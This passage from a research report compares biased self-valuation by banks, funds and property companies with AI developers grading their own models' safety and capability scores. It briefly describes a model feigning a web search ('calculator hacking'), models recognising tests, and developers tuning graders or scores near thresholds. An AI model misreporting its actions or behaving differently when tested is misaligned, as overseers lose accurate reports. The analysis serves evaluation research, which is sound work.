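A company that issues a bond also reports a fair value for it, as a debt it owes. *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Berfeld, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares issuers' values with those of mutual funds and insurers that held the same securities. The sample has 1,434 issuer values from 2017 to 2019, and the securities had an average of 54 investors each. Issuers gave the highest value 19.2% of the time and the lowest 20.2%. If every party were equally likely to give the highest or the lowest value, each figure would be 3.6%.

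These results are less striking than they look, because several investors can share the highest or lowest value. The mutual funds' valuations were the highest 8.2% of the time and the lowest 15.8% of the time, also well above 3.6%. Issuers reported the highest value clearly more often than the funds did, but the lowest only slightly more often. This agrees with Berfeld and colleagues' regressions, in which the tendency towards the highest value was more robust than the tendency towards the lowest.

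Berfeld and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the parties treat illiquidity, the difficulty of selling a bond quickly, although issuers may benefit from a high value because it suggests that the company is a safe borrower. An investor who may need to sell will lower the value to account for illiquidity, while the issuer has less reason to. Issuers were most likely to give the highest value when few investors held the security and little of it had traded. The parties also disagreed about whether the same bond had an active market, with issuers labelling 18.9% of their values Level 1, compared with 7.4% for insurers and almost none for mutual funds.

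Berfeld and colleagues also dropped investors' values that differed from the issuer's by more than 5%, to keep out data errors. This would have removed any extreme exaggeration too. Their comparison shows that a party's position affects its valuation, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of motive from the effect of point of view as clearly as Plosser and Santos's tests do.

Mutual funds also price the same bonds differently. Morningstar, an investment research firm, inferred the prices that US funds used and found wide differences, especially at the end of March 2020. If a fund's prices are too high, investors who sell the fund's shares receive too much and those who buy them pay too much.

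Funds can misvalue bonds in either direction. Cici, Gibson and Merrick (2011), in *Missing the marks?*, compared the month-end values funds gave to identical corporate bonds and found patterns consistent with managers smoothing their returns. A manager can do this by valuing bonds slightly too high after a bad month and slightly too low after a good one, which makes the fund look less risky. These errors could average close to zero over a year, so researchers who tested only for inflated values would miss them. Researchers also need to check whether the errors follow what the manager stands to gain at the time.

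*Missing the marks?* found more signs of smoothing among funds with ambiguous valuation policies and among funds holding hard-to-value bonds. Public trading data may also help align values. In *Market Transparency and the Marking Precision of Bond Mutual Fund Managers*, Cici, Gibson and colleagues (2014) report that funds' values for the same bond moved closer together after databases of bond trades and credit-default prices became available.

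### When the consensus misleads

Agreement between holders is weaker evidence that a value is right if they share a source. Insurers take about 94% of their bond values from third parties. If many use the same pricing service and it overvalues a bond, the inflated value becomes the consensus, and an insurer that reports the right value appears to be wrong.

Holders can also copy one another. Plosser and Santos warn that if regulators formally compare banks, a bank may report what it expects the others to report instead of what it believes. Suppose three banks privately estimate a borrower's default risk at 1%, 2% and 3%, and each expects the consensus to be 1%. If each reports the midpoint between its own estimate and that consensus, the reports are 1%, 1.5% and 2%. The range halves and the median falls from 2% to 1.5%. A supervisor who judged the estimates by their range would conclude that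 they had improved, although nobody has learned anything new about the borrower.

Another problem is that the consensus among a borrower's lenders can become more optimistic without any bank changing its estimate, because the pessimists leave. Jin and colleagues found that banks with a gloomier view of a borrower than their fellow lenders were more likely to drop out of the syndicate over the following year.

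A bank's risk estimate can also differ from the consensus for legitimate reasons. Banks with a longer relationship with a borrower reported lower risk, possibly because they knew more about the company than the loan's other lenders did. Comparing estimates with the consensus can't distinguish a well-informed bank from a self-serving one unless researchers can also link the gap to the bank's stake in the result, as Plosser and Santos did with capital.

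### Several graders on the same transcripts

The equivalent test for AI would give the same transcripts to graders from several parties, such as the developer, a competitor and an outside institute. Some self-preference experiments already do part of this. In *CAREBench*, judges from three companies scored the same responses, and in Ansari and colleagues' medical test, eight judges ranked the same answers. But the researchers wrote the judges' instructions in both experiments, so neither compared the complete graders that developers build.

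A full version would have every party submit its own grader and apply it to transcripts from every developer's model. Suppose the graders report these shares of unsafe responses:

| Who built the grader | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 3% | 6% |
| Developer B | 5% | 4% |
| Outside institute | 5% | 5% |

A's grader rates A's model 3 points safer than B's, while B's grader rates it 1 point less safe. The 4-point disagreement means that at least one developer's grader favours its own model, but the first two rows aren't enough to work out how much of it comes from each grader. The institute's grader finds no difference between the models. Relative to that result, A's grader favours A's model by 3 points and B's grader favours B's by 1. A grader that was equally strict or lenient with both models would show no favouritism in this calculation.

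This result alone would not identify the cause. If the institute ran A's grader model with the institute's own rubric and the 3-point lean disappeared, A's rubric or threshold would be the likely source. If the lean remained, self-preference would be more plausible. To test for favourable drift, researchers would need to compare cases where A has more or less at stake, as the banks did when their capital fell. They could give the same transcripts to the graders A uses for published results and to those it uses for internal research, then check whether only the first group is more lenient than other parties' graders.

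Having both graders score the same transcripts also makes small biases easier to detect. Suppose an unbiased grader flags 5% of responses and the developer's grader flags 3.6%, a gap the size of the family leniency in *CAREBench*. If the two grade separate samples, each must grade about 3,300 responses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If they grade the same responses and disagree on 4% of them, about 1,600 are enough, because differences between the transcripts no longer add noise to the comparison.

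AI researchers could avoid some of the problems in the financial studies. A grader can score any transcript, so the comparison doesn't depend on who owns what, and it doesn't lose low valuations as a financial comparison can when pessimistic holders sell. To discourage copying, an organiser could collect all verdicts before showing any party the others' results. A developer that knew which graders its rivals usually use could still tune its own to agree with them.

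Blind spots that the graders share, like those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, would remain. The equivalent of Hanley and colleagues' check against sale prices would be to have experts who had not seen the graders' verdicts label a random sample of the transcripts, including some that every grader passed.

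## Firms' own estimates compared with later outcomes

Later defaults, trading losses and company sales can show how accurate an old estimate was, but comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower does not show which bank is right.

### Default estimates that set a bank's own capital

Germany adopted the Basel II rules in 2007. Under the standard approach, a bank held the same capital for nearly every unsecured company loan, however risky it thought the borrower was. Under the new approach, the capital depended on the bank's own estimate of how likely the borrower was to default. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose the new approach. These banks were mostly large and held about half of the loans in a sample of 1,603 banks.

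These banks could not switch all their loans to the new rules at once. They divided the loans into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, each with its own set of risk models. Before a portfolio could move, the bank had to show that it had used the models internally for at least three years, and the supervisor had to examine and approve them. Supervisors held back models with too little data or poor results and lacked the staff to examine every model at once. The transition took up to five years, so the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old. It reported default estimates for both groups, but only the estimates for loans under the new rules affected its capital.

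Behn and colleagues compared the estimates from 2008 to 2012 with the defaults that followed within a year.

| | Loans still under the old rules | Loans under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly observations | 59,000 | 237,985 |
| Average estimated default risk | 2.62% | 1.76% |
| Share that defaulted | 2.17% | 2.59% |
| Average risk weight under the new formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

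The estimates that did not affect capital were slightly too high, while those that did were too low by 0.83 percentage points. (An earlier draft, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 points.) The shortfall was about 1.5 points in 2008 and 0.3 points in 2010, but it appeared in all five years, so the recession cannot fully explain it.

Loans under the new rules defaulted more often but had lower risk weights, so banks held less capital against them. Banks initially recorded similar losses on both groups of loans. After later corrections to whole portfolios, losses were 0.64 to 0.78 points higher under the new rules.

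### The same borrower under both rules

The two groups contained different borrowers, so the models might have failed because their borrowers were harder to assess. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that borrowed from at least two of the 45 banks, with one loan under each set of rules. Suppose banks A and B both lend to a machine manufacturer, and only A's loan has moved to the new rules. Both banks must estimate the chance that the manufacturer defaults within a year, but only A needs less capital if its estimate is lower. The terms of each loan don't affect this estimate, because the capital formula accounts for collateral separately.

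For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital than when they did not. The difference remained after Behn and colleagues removed each bank's average optimism in each year, so it did not arise only because optimistic banks had moved more of their loans into the group where estimates affected capital. If the median estimate of 0.38% was 22% to 29% too low, the required capital for a €100 unsecured loan should have been between €5.85 and €6.09 instead of €5.19.

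Even under the old rules, banks had an incentive that could affect their estimates. They submitted them when applying for model approval, so they had a reason to make them accurate. The comparison may therefore be between estimates that helped a model win approval and estimates that later reduced the capital banks had to hold. A developer could create a similar gap by tuning a grader carefully for a validation study and then applying it less carefully to published results.

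Banks began the approval process with the portfolios for which they had the most data, so the new-rule estimates should have been better. The models for those portfolios were better at distinguishing firms that would default from those that would not. But a model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them, just as a safety grader can identify the worst responses and still report too low a rate of unsafe ones.

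### How approved models produced low estimates

Supervisors had approved the models behind these low estimates. An existing loan's estimate did not change noticeably when the loan moved to the new rules, so supervisors had no sudden drop to detect. The shortfall came mainly from new lending. It was larger for loans issued in the year after the reform than for loans issued in the year before, by 0.8 points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans under the old rules showed no such difference.

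A bank could not change an approved model without permission, but some inputs, such as the quality of a firm's management, were matters of judgement. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record such information when it was unfavourable, once doing so raised their capital requirements, but their data do not show that banks left it out.

Supervisors also examined one model at a time, which makes a shortfall hard to prove. Suppose a bank puts the annual default risk of 1,000 loans at 0.38% and the true figure is 0.54%. The supervisor would see an average of 5.4 defaults a year instead of 3.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the supervisor would need about 10,000 loan-years, or a decade of data. In practice it takes longer, because recessions cause many defaults at once. Behn and colleagues could detect the pattern because they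 had data on all 45 banks.

Several findings suggest that self-interest was a cause. Under the Basel formula, banks reduce their required capital most by lowering estimates that are already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Accidental errors would produce part of this gap, since sorting loans by their estimates puts those with accidentally low ones in the bottom group. But such errors would also make the estimates in the top group too high, and those were too low as well. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

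Banks with less capital also reported lower risk for the same firm, as Plosser and Santos found in the United States. For loans from the best-capitalised banks, the estimates were too high rather than too low.

A less suspicious explanation is that a firm tends to borrow from whichever bank considers it safest. New loans would then end up at banks whose models were too optimistic about those borrowers, even if every model was right on average. This is the same selection effect as choosing the lowest score from ten graders. However, a bank that considered a borrower safe should have offered it a low interest rate, and the banks charged more for loans under the new rules, even to the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the risk, but the researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayments and could do so for only about 12,000 observations.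 They do not rule out that selection contributed, nor do they accuse the banks of fraud.

### Trading losses above the stated limit

Outcomes arrive much sooner for trading risk. Each trading day on which a bank loses more than its reported one-in-100-day loss counts as an exception. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure, so banks that report accurately should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter, however much risk they take.

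Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted exceptions, or days when a bank's trading loss exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate, at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, close to the expected number, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Testing only the average for the whole period would have missed the excess of exceptions during the crisis, when accurate figures mattered most.

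A market crash causes exceptions even at banks with unbiased models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another in the same quarter and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' capital relative to its assets) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They estimate that such a bank's reported risk was about 20% too low. The link was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the same difference in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

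A single bank's record rarely shows whether the bank was biased or unlucky. Regulators step up scrutiny and raise the capital requirement once a bank has five exceptions in a year, which are days when its losses exceed its stated limit. If exceptions are independent, a bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of reaching five in 250 trading days. A bank whose limit is low enough to make exceptions twice as likely still has a 44% chance of having four or fewer. When trading results follow a normal distribution, understating the limit by only 12% doubles the expected number of exceptions.

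Begley and colleagues also used this penalty to test for motive. A bank with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters could expect extra scrutiny anyway, so it had less to lose from further exceptions. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the following quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply between three exceptions and four. But only 24 observations were in the higher group, and bad days cluster in turbulent markets, so this is weaker evidence than the link with equity.

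### Private equity values and later sales

A private equity fund buys companies, holds them for years and then sells them. Its managers usually try to raise money for their next fund after five or six years, before they have sold many of the companies. Investors must then rely partly on the managers' own valuations. If managers value a company at $115 million and later sell it for the $100 million it is worth, the fund has to report a 13% loss on it. Researchers therefore look for valuations that rise while managers are raising money and fall afterwards.

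Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, compared the reported returns of 2,071 funds with the stock market. About half of the funds bought established companies and half invested in start-ups. More than 80% of the funds' managers went on to raise another fund. For these managers, returns above the market shrank after the fundraising but stayed positive on average. For managers who never raised another fund, reported values beat the market during what was probably their last attempt to raise money, then fell behind it as the fund sold its remaining companies.

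This suggests that some managers of weak funds inflated the funds' values and that investors mostly recognized it. Funds whose performance later dropped were also less likely to have raised a successor fund. Their chances were roughly 8 to 12 percentage points lower, a difference about as large as the gain from ranking in the top third of similar funds.

However, the evidence on failed fundraising is indirect, because Brown and colleagues could not observe failed attempts and assumed they happened about three years before a fund's last report. Some managers may have delayed fundraising and then been unlucky with their remaining investments. Investors may also have rejected managers for weaknesses other than inflated values.

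The best funds appear to have valued their investments cautiously. They tended to report relatively low returns in their early years and relatively high ones after about year seven, when actual sales increasingly determined the figures. A fund already ahead of its competitors gains little from a higher valuation, and a low valuation protects its reputation if a company later does badly.

Baik (2022), in *Private equity fund valuation management during fundraising*, likewise found that in Europe, funds whose managers had little reputation to protect inflated their valuations more. Managers could raise the assumptions in a valuation, such as the multiple of earnings a buyer would pay, or influence the earnings that the companies in the fund reported.

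Values can also fall after fundraising, even if no one inflated them, if managers raise money when their record looks best. Huether (2019), in *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?*, examined individual investments and favours this explanation. Strong early investments had gained value well before the fundraising, while weak later ones lost value mainly afterwards. In an outcome test of whole funds, this timing would look like inflation.

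### Safety claims that outcomes can check

A loan defaults whether or not the bank predicted it. Few AI safety claims meet an outcome that is equally independent of the developer.

Safety claims about common behaviour come closest to being checkable against later outcomes. If a developer reports how often a model produces forbidden sexual content or lies about using a tool, it can monitor conversations after release and count such cases within days. But a grader usually does the counting, so a mistaken definition of "unsafe" can affect both the score before release and the count after it.

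Victims, police and journalists can report incidents and misuse without relying on the developer's grader. A fraud that investigators trace to a model's advice shows that a safeguard failed in that case. Such reports do not give a failure rate, because many victims never learn that a model was involved, and the number of reports also depends on how many people use the model and how closely the press follows it. An incident can therefore disprove a claim that a failure never happens, but a lack of reports is poor evidence that failures are rare.

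Rare catastrophic behaviour produces too few outcomes to test a developer's estimates. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10 million conversations, a developer needs about 30 million conversations without a failure, and a monitor that would have recognised one. Only the disaster that the safeguards are meant to prevent could refute a claim that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon.

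Outcomes are also missing for models that a developer withholds because they scored badly. Banks likewise never learn whether the loan applicants they rejected would have repaid. Comparing grades with outcomes can therefore show that a grader passed an unsafe model, but not that it failed a safe one.

### Release forecasts checked against real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of misbehaviour made before OpenAI released a model with measurements made afterwards. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. A grader based on GPT-5 measured how often these replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, and after the release it measured the same categories in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations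 from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Williams and colleagues also tested how well OpenAI's system cards predict changes in behaviour. The cards report results on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these results predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulated conversations predicted it 92% of the time. Both figures are rough because they come from at most 27 comparisons. The system-card prompts are deliberately difficult and still useful for stress tests, but a better score on them did not reliably indicate that users would see less misbehaviour.

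One reason may be that models can recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of real ones. The figure for the simulated conversations was much closer to the figure for real ones.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. The calculator hacking error made the model look safer than it was, but they mostly report the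 size of errors without their direction, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasts tended to favour OpenAI.

The same grader produced the forecast and the outcome, so the test cannot detect errors that affect both equally. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies are truly unsafe before and after the release, and the grader misses 70% of them. The forecast and the measured outcome are both 30, so the prediction looks perfect. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they acknowledge that the results depend on the graders' accuracy. The study is therefore a good test of whether the prompts represent real use, but a weak test of the grader's accuracy.

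Outside experts could fill this gap by labelling a random sample of real replies, including many that the grader passed. OpenAI says in a blog post that user conversations are private and that developers usually cannot share them with outside researchers. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to publish. Using 100,000 of these conversations per model, they correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. Their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. An outsider can use WildChat and a different grader to make a rough forecast, but still needs the developer's data to check it.

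## Pressure near thresholds, and studies that find no bias or caution

In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, an extra dollar of reported value is worth the same to every manager, so strong and weak firms inflate their reports equally. Loan agreements and capital rules make that dollar worth more to some firms than to others. A company that just misses its lender's limit can face higher interest and stricter terms, while one comfortably within the limit gains little from another dollar.

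Suppose that reaching a limit *T* is worth *G* to a firm, and that nothing else about its reported value matters. Inflating the true value *v* by *b* still costs *cb*²/2. A firm below the limit needs *b* = *T* − *v*, so inflating pays only if

*c*(*T* − *v*)²/2 < *G*, or *T* − *v* < √(2*G*/*c*).

If *G* is 2 and *c* is 1, firms less than 2 units short of the limit report exactly *T*, and all others report the truth. Reports then pile up at the limit and leave a gap just below it. If exaggeration becomes four times as costly, the range shrinks to 1 unit.

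### Property values near a loan limit

Loan conditions of this kind are called covenants. Mehnaz, Rahman and Kabir (2023), in *Covenant violation concern and investors’ pricing of Level 3 fair value adjustments*, studied them at 54 Australian property companies, using 445 yearly observations from 2007 to 2019. Property made up 72% of the companies' assets on average. Nearly all of it was valued at Level 3, and changes in the estimated values counted towards profit. The two most common covenants were a cap on gearing (debt as a share of assets), typically 50%, and a minimum for interest coverage (earnings divided by interest expense), typically 2.

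Mehnaz and colleagues classed a company as close to violation if its gearing was above 50% or its coverage was below 2. They excluded that year's changes in property values from both ratios so that a company could not avoid this classification by inflating its values.

Companies with low coverage reported changes in value that were higher by 10.5% of their stock-market value, after controls for company size, property holdings, the national property market and other factors. The estimate for highly geared companies was −3.3%, which could easily be due to chance.

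One explanation for the difference is arithmetic. A company might have $100 million of property, $52 million of debt, $3 million of yearly interest and $5.7 million of earnings before any change in property values.

| Covenant | Ratio now | Limit | Increase in property value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest coverage | 1.9 | At least 2 | 0.3% |
| Gearing | 52% | At most 50% | 4% |

The whole gain counts towards earnings, which are small compared with the property's value, so a tiny revaluation is enough to restore the coverage ratio. This works only if the lender counts revaluation gains as earnings. A few companies disclosed that their lenders exclude them, but most did not mention it. Mehnaz and colleagues suggest instead that auditors and lenders watched highly geared companies more closely, since most of these also had low coverage. The two effects are also hard to separate, because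 only 54 observations were above the gearing limit and 39 of those had low coverage.

The study is suggestive but not strong evidence of drift. It uses industry median limits rather than each company's own, and it counts a company far beyond a limit as "close" to it. In the raw averages, companies close to violation reported lower changes in value than the rest, so the result depends on the controls. One control is whether the company made a loss, which a large write-down can itself cause.

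In eight cases, a company violated a covenant. Only two raised their property values that year, perhaps because no defensible increase would have been enough to prevent the violation. Six had raised them the year before, but this is unremarkable because 83% of all observations in the sample were increases.

Investors seem to have noticed the incentive. A dollar of reported gains was associated with about 48 cents of extra stock-market value at companies far from a limit and 13 cents at those close to one. Investors also discounted gains at highly geared companies, where Mehnaz and colleagues found no inflated gains, so a discount shows only that investors suspect bias.

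### Banks short of capital

Banks face a similar limit in their minimum capital requirements. Robinson, Smith and Valencia found higher unrealised Level 3 gains at banks near key capital ratios (*Does Managerial Opportunism Explain the Differential Pricing of Level 3 Fair Value Estimates?*). But low capital often coincides with other pressures, such as a need to meet profit targets.

*Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis* separates banks' incentive to protect regulatory capital from their incentive to report good profits by comparing countries. In October 2008, the International Accounting Standards Board let banks move financial assets out of the fair value categories, so that further price falls would no longer reduce their reported equity. Some countries already excluded unrealised gains and losses on one class of these assets from regulatory capital.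 Banks there gained no regulatory capital by moving that class, but any pressure to report good profits was the same as elsewhere.

Banks with the tightest capital were the most likely to reclassify assets. They were significantly less likely to do so where local rules had removed the capital benefit, which is good evidence that capital was the motive. Reclassifying added about €19.1 billion to the sample banks' regulatory capital at the end of 2008, roughly 9% of the total from all the measures they used to strengthen it. But the new rule allowed reclassification, so the study cannot show that banks would also misstate a value.

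*Accounting Discretion of Banks During a Financial Crisis* (Huizinga and Laeven, 2009) compares banks' books with their share prices to look for misstated values. Investors valued real estate loans and mortgage-backed securities well below the banks' own figures, especially after the US mortgage crisis began. Banks, and distressed banks in particular, also classified mortgage-backed securities in ways that increased their book value. The published version, *Bank valuation and accounting discretion during a financial crisis* (2012), also concludes that banks overstated the value of distressed assets and their regulatory capital.

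This design can detect overstatement, but a bank's share price also reflects things not in its books, such as future business with its customers. Calomiris and Nissim (2012), in *Crisis-Related Shifts in the Market Valuation of Banking Activities*, estimate that each dollar of loans added more than five cents to a bank's market value before the crisis and slightly reduced it during the crisis. They could predict more than three-quarters of the fall in banks' market-to-book ratios between 2006 and the end of 2008 from changes in fundamentals. Unrecognised losses may have contributed, but they probably explain less of the fall than Huizinga and Laeven's interpretation suggests.

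The share-price evidence is particularly hard to interpret for weak banks. If they inflated their assets the most, investors should have discounted those assets the most, yet the estimated discounts were smaller for distressed banks. Huizinga and Laeven argue that government support protected these banks from part of the losses. Their case against weak banks therefore rests more on how the banks classified securities. But Calomiris and Nissim note that US rules required banks to record reclassified securities at their current fair value, so reclassification should not have raised book values unless supervisors tolerated violations.

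Other studies measure how much banks use Level 3, which shows an opportunity for bias but not bias itself. Yao, Percy and colleagues (2018), in *Determinants of discretionary fair value measurements*, studied international banks from 2009 to 2013 and found that the use of Level 3 inputs was associated with characteristics of the bank and its country, and that transfers into Level 3 were related to changes in the bank. *Do US commercial banks use FAS 157 to manage earnings?* reports that large banks and poor performers use Level 3 inputs more. But a struggling bank may own more assets that have stopped trading, which belong in Level 3.

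*Changes in the Measurement of Fair Value* comes closer to a test for clustering. It covers 394 US banks from 2007 to 2011 and counts the quarters in which a bank's earnings per share matched analysts' forecasts or beat them by at most one cent, which happened about 10% of the time. After the US standard setter loosened its fair value rules in April 2009, banks were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to land in this range if their Level 2 and 3 assets had grown that quarter. There was no significant link before the change. The result was weaker when the analysis used how much these assets grew rather than whether they grew, and it does not show that any bank changed a particular value to reach the forecast.

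### Deliberate write-downs in bad quarters

A firm with no hope of reaching its target may do the opposite and write its assets down too far, which accountants call a "big bath". The firm will disappoint investors anyway, and the lower values make it easier to report gains later.

Fiechter and Meyer, in *Big Bath Accounting using Fair Value Measurement Discretion during the Financial Crisis*, looked for this at 552 US banks between early 2008 and early 2009. They predicted each bank's Level 3 gains and losses from its size, debt, Level 3 holdings and other characteristics, and treated the unexplained part as discretionary. They ranked the quarterly results by profit excluding this part. In the worst 5%, the discretionary part averaged a loss of 4.8% of equity, compared with a gain of 0.3% in the rest.

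The design can detect unusually large write-downs but can't show whether they were excessive. A bank with unusually bad loans probably also held unusually bad Level 3 assets, in which case honest write-downs would look discretionary.

Fiechter and Meyer also report that the worst performers were more likely to turn a loss into a profit in the next quarter by reversing their write-downs. They assume that a bank reversed its entire discretionary loss within one quarter, and they count a switch if the bank reported a profit smaller than that loss. A larger write-down makes this condition easier to meet, even for a bank that reversed nothing. Only about a third of the worst-performing 10% reported a profit in the next quarter.

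Banks with capital ratios between 8% (the minimum) and 11% reported discretionary gains and losses that did not differ significantly from those of better-capitalised banks. This seems to conflict with Robinson and colleagues' finding, but the band included about a quarter of the banks, and many of them may have been too far above the minimum to feel much pressure.

### Little bias, caution and better information

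In *The curious case of Level 3 instruments*, Glasscock, Harless and Dorminey (2017) examined whether firms with aggressive accounting also used Level 3 values to manipulate their results. They found little evidence of a link between Level 3 values and other signs of earnings management.

A test like this could detect firms that inflate everything, but it could miss those that use Level 3 values instead of other methods. Such substitution is plausible because Fiechter and Meyer found lower Level 3 gains at banks with higher other income. Glasscock and colleagues also suggest that the limited disclosures required at the time may explain their result. Their study is therefore weak evidence that Level 3 values were free of drift.

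Badia, Duro and colleagues (2017), in *Conditionally conservative fair value measurements*, found that firms with a larger share of Level 2 and 3 holdings reported fair value income more conservatively, meaning they recorded bad news more readily than good news. Badia and colleagues think these firms were trying to reduce the discount investors apply to values they cannot check.

The study used US data from 2007 to 2014. According to IESE's *The conservative bias in asset fair value measurements* (2017), a summary by the business school where three of the researchers worked, firms with knowledgeable investors were more cautious, while firms that only just met or beat their earnings targets were less cautious. A similar pattern of caution appeared in the oil and gas reserves reported by US and Canadian firms.

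This design measures how firms respond to news, so it can't show whether their values were right to begin with. A firm could value a $100 asset at $110, promptly record all of a later $20 fall, and still value it $10 too high. But the design can detect whether firms are less cautious near a target, and the researchers found that they were.

Discretion can also make values more informative. A bank that sells a mortgage often keeps the right to collect the borrower's payments for a fee, and it may know better than outsiders how long that income will last. *Discussion of “The financial reporting of fair value based on managerial inputs”* (2013) examines Altamuro and Zhang's study of these servicing rights. Regulators and industry associations recommended Level 3 for the rights, but 25% of banks reported them at Level 2. Altamuro and Zhang found that Level 3 values reflected the rights' cash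 flows and risks better than Level 2 values did.

The comparison is useful because both groups valued the same type of asset. But the banks chose their own level, and the market for servicing rights is concentrated and illiquid, so the market inputs may have been unusually poor. The design also could not detect uniform inflation, because if every Level 3 value were 10% too high, the values would track future fees just as closely.

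Evidence on other assets is mixed. *The impact of SFAS 157 on fair value accounting and future bank performance* cites a 2016 study by Bratten and colleagues in which some fair value adjustments at US banks predicted earnings one and two years ahead. *Fair Value Accounting and Earnings Persistence*, which covers international banks, links more persistent earnings to Level 1 assets but not to Level 2 or 3 assets. The Australian companies' property gains did not significantly predict their operating cash flows over the next two years. Mehnaz and colleagues think this is because rents rose more slowly than property prices.

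### Why the findings differ

Distance from a target can explain much of the apparent conflict. Suppose that 10 of 100 banks are just short of a target and value their assets 3% too high. Another 10 have no chance of reaching it and value theirs 3% too low, and the other 80 are accurate. The average error is zero even though a fifth of the banks misvalue their assets. A study of all 100 could correctly report no average bias, while a study of either group of 10 would find a 3% bias.

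Being close to a limit matters only if crossing it has consequences. Lenders sometimes waive a covenant violation, and a company that expects a waiver has little reason to inflate its values. Likewise, banks reclassified fewer assets where doing so brought them no extra capital.

How the reported value is used also matters. Investors can discount a value they distrust, and a firm that will need their trust again has a reason to be cautious. A covenant or capital ratio is calculated from the reported value with no discount, which corresponds to β = 1 in Fischer and Verrecchia's model. The same firm might therefore report cautiously in ordinary years, when investors are its main audience, and generously when a ratio is about to fall below its limit.

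Altamuro and Zhang's result is a reason to let managers use their private knowledge when they set values. Those values can still drift, and the result is compatible with checking their average level against later income.

### Capability levels in AI safety policies

Some AI developers' safety policies set capability levels at which the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release. One such level is the ability to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. A developer whose model scores just above a level therefore has much to gain from a slightly lower score.

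In a capability test, the errors that favour the developer differ from those in a test of harmless responses. The model looks less dangerous if the grader is too strict about what counts as a correct answer, or if the model gets too few attempts or poor tools. A developer could defend each of these choices, as a fund can defend the growth rate it assumes.

A researcher testing whether scores cluster just below a threshold would need numerical scores and a threshold that the developer fixed before seeing the results. Some decisions have neither. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The researcher would also need every result, including those for unreleased versions. If the developer can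 revise a test and publish only the last score, the published scores could cluster through selection alone.

The test also needs many results near the limit. Without drift, scores in a narrow band around the limit should fall on either side about equally often. If developers moved a third of the scores just above the limit to just below it, two-thirds of the scores in the band would be below the limit. Detecting this shift with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 70 independent results within the band. A developer that tested a new model every two weeks would need more than two and a half years to produce that many, even if every score fell within the band. Repeated tests of one model would not help much, because their errors are related. Pooling several developers' results would be quicker, if the researcher measured each score's distance from its own limit.

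Scores can also cluster near a limit for reasons other than bias. A test with 50 questions allows only steps of 2 percentage points, so a limit between two steps can distort the count of scores near it. Researchers could check for this by looking for similar clusters at points on the same scale where crossing has no consequences. They could also examine models that already have the required safeguards, since their developers gain less from a low score.

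Even if the limit caused the clustering, that would not prove that the measurements had drifted. A developer may keep a model below the limit by stopping its training early or removing dangerous material from its training data. Either step lowers the model's actual capability, just as a property company lowers its actual gearing when it repays debt to meet a limit. To tell the two explanations apart, an outside evaluator would have to test the same models with its own grader and try hard to bring out their full ability. If the outside scores also cluster below the limit, the models are less capable. If the scores are spread evenly across it, the developer's measurements are the more likely cause.

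With outside scores, researchers could also use a test that needs fewer models. They would group the models by outside score, much as Mehnaz and colleagues sorted companies by ratios that excluded the year's revaluations, and compare the developer's scores with the outside ones in each group. Suppose the limit is 50%, and the developer's scores match outside scores near 30% and 70% but are 4 points lower than outside scores between 50% and 54%. A grader that is equally strict with every model would not produce that pattern.

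## Whether auditors, supervisors and outside valuers reduced the bias

Auditors, supervisors and pricing services were already checking many of the firms whose valuations were biased, so these checks did not prevent the bias, though they may have reduced it. To find out whether they did, researchers have compared firms that faced stronger and weaker checks, and looked at what firms did when the checks changed.

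### State supervisors and reference prices

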